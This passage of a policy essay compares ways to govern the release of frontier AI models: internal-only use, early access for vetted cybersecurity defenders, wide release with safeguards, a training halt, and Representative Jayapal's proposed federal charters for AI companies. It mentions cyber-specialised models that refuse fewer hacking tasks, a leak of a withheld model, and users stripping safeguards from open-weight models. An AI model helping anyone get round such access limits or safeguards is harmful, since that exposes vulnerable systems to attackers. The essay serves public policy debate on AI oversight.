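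Keeping a model private protects the public from malicious customers, but it also leaves that decision to a few executives. Hatheway (2026) objected to this in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. She thinks a safety system that depends on who is chief executive does not count as a system. She also distrusts a government review that the companies help to design.

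Permanent internal use would therefore need the strictest supervision of the four, and the public could help least. Inspectors would have to see how staff use the model, what it can access and who can change its instructions. If the company's executives refused to cooperate, only a regulator with legal powers could overrule them.

#### Give selected organisations access first

Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for cybersecurity. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* lists JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft among the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI used a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two of its models for approved defenders from spring 2026. OpenAI gave the first, GPT-5.4 Cyber, extra hacking skills. GPT-5.5 Cyber, announced three weeks later, differed from the ordinary GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing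 fewer security tasks.

Limiting access to approved organizations is meant to let defenders use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that pre-release testing could give defenders more time, and that limits on access may help in the short run. But they point out that the advantage won't last, because open-weight models are only months behind, and that the approved lists leave out many of the places most at risk, such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices.

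Giving more organisations early access protects more people but makes that access harder to secure. If 20 organisations get a model eight weeks early and each repairs ten serious flaws a week, together they repair 1,600. If 400 organisations with less expertise each repair five a week in the same period, they repair 16,000, but access could leak from 20 times as many places. The contractor leak of Mythos Preview shows that this can happen.

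Whoever writes the list also gains power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI because the national security risks are real. He fears that intelligence agencies and political appointees will hold that control permanently, and he asks for security measures that distribute some of the power. According to Mint, the administration initially barred only non-Americans from using Fable in June, and Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. A list based on nationality protects shared software poorly, because an unrepaired flaw in a French hospital's system may also exist in an American one.

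The editorial describes an evaluation period followed by staggered release as "a good start" but calls for formal rules. Elected leaders would decide how much risk to tolerate, without managing each release. Rules could also require a company to publish who is eligible, let rejected applicants appeal, and set a date by which it must widen access or explain why not.

#### Release widely with safeguards

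Ball is a prominent supporter of this position. In the article he wrote after Anthropic announced Mythos, he argued that a country wins the AI race by getting the technology into use throughout its economy. He rejects nationalising the leading companies, partly because foreigners make up as much as half of their research staff and a government project might not be able to employ them. He also opposes licences like those for new drugs, because he doubts one agency could handle all of AI's varied risks and thinks both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on it. He doesn't think governments can leave AI alone, but he wants private organisations to do much of the checking of companies' safety claims. Ball works for OpenAI, which sells access to its models and would benefit from wide release, though he says his newsletter doesn't speak for the company.

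The Indian Express reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have argued against slowing AI development. Their companies have a commercial interest in whether it slows.

The history of computer security gives some support to wide release. Automated programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download many of them. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had better access to the systems being tested and the money to run the tools. They admit that such transitions can be rough, as in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also worry that temporary restrictions tend to grow. The US government once investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, a technology that later made online banking possible.

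Safeguards on a public product do not affect the version without them. Anthropic could sell Fable to everyone and still have Mythos on its servers, so wide release does not remove the need for rules on internal use. With an open-weight model, users can remove the safeguards themselves. Wide release is easiest to defend when the developer controls access, can improve its filters and can stop serving the model if the filters fail. Many open-source advocates want a broader policy than this.

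#### Stop training stronger models

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause in advanced development until Congress creates a safety agency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants an international halt. Some people inside the companies share part of their concern. MacCarthy and Beier report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Such estimates are personal judgements, not based on any record of similar events, so the exact number deserves little weight. But even a much smaller chance of extinction would be a serious reason to stop.

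MacCarthy and Beier explain why a company that fears the technology may build it anyway. They compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company does better by racing, getting 4 points instead of 3 if its rival slows down and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 point each. A 2-point penalty would lower the scores for racing to 2 and −1, below the 3 and 0 for slowing down, so both would slow down.

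The penalty has to apply to every serious competitor, including those in other countries, and someone has to detect violations. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this is possible for long. Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are public knowledge and training becomes cheaper every year. Their objection is weaker for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips and are hard to hide. A halt limited to those runs might work for some years, until more efficient training let smaller runs produce equally capable models.

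A halt would also leave today's models in place. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have the most capable ones and would face less new competition. They would still have to protect the models' weights and supervise the agents. Inspectors would need to check how companies use existing models as well as whether they are training new ones.

### Federal charters for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposes requiring AI companies to hold a public charter to operate, as national banks must. She released the framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. It is not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress, and a smaller one a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have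 to seek approval again every ten years.

Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to prove the system safe in an isolated government facility. By itself, this requirement would encourage companies to keep such systems private. But several of Jayapal's other conditions would apply whether or not the company released anything. The company would have a legal duty to prevent systemic risks. Executives would certify compliance every three months under penalty of perjury, an independent safety officer would report to the board, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. These conditions could cover internal use if the eventual bill makes that clear.

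Jayapal also wants to limit the power of AI companies. They could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and they could not operate search engines or social media. Their boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Google, which has a search engine, its own chips and the Gemini models, would presumably have to break up or give up part of its business. The framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how a firm would separate its parts, so it isn't yet clear exactly which companies it would affect.

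Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the proposal. She said that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public conditions before doing business, "and AI companies should be no different". Banks are a good comparison for continuing supervision, which the current state laws mostly lack.

The vote in Congress is the weakest part. Lawmakers have passed none of the main frontier bills, and they would have to decide separately on every company that reached a $1 billion valuation, which a start-up could do in a single funding round. Established companies could afford to lobby for their own charters and against their competitors', which is the political pressure that Ball fears from licensing. A ten-year charter would also outlast about 20 generations of models at OpenAI's recent rate of replacement, so the inspectors would have to provide nearly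 all of the protection.
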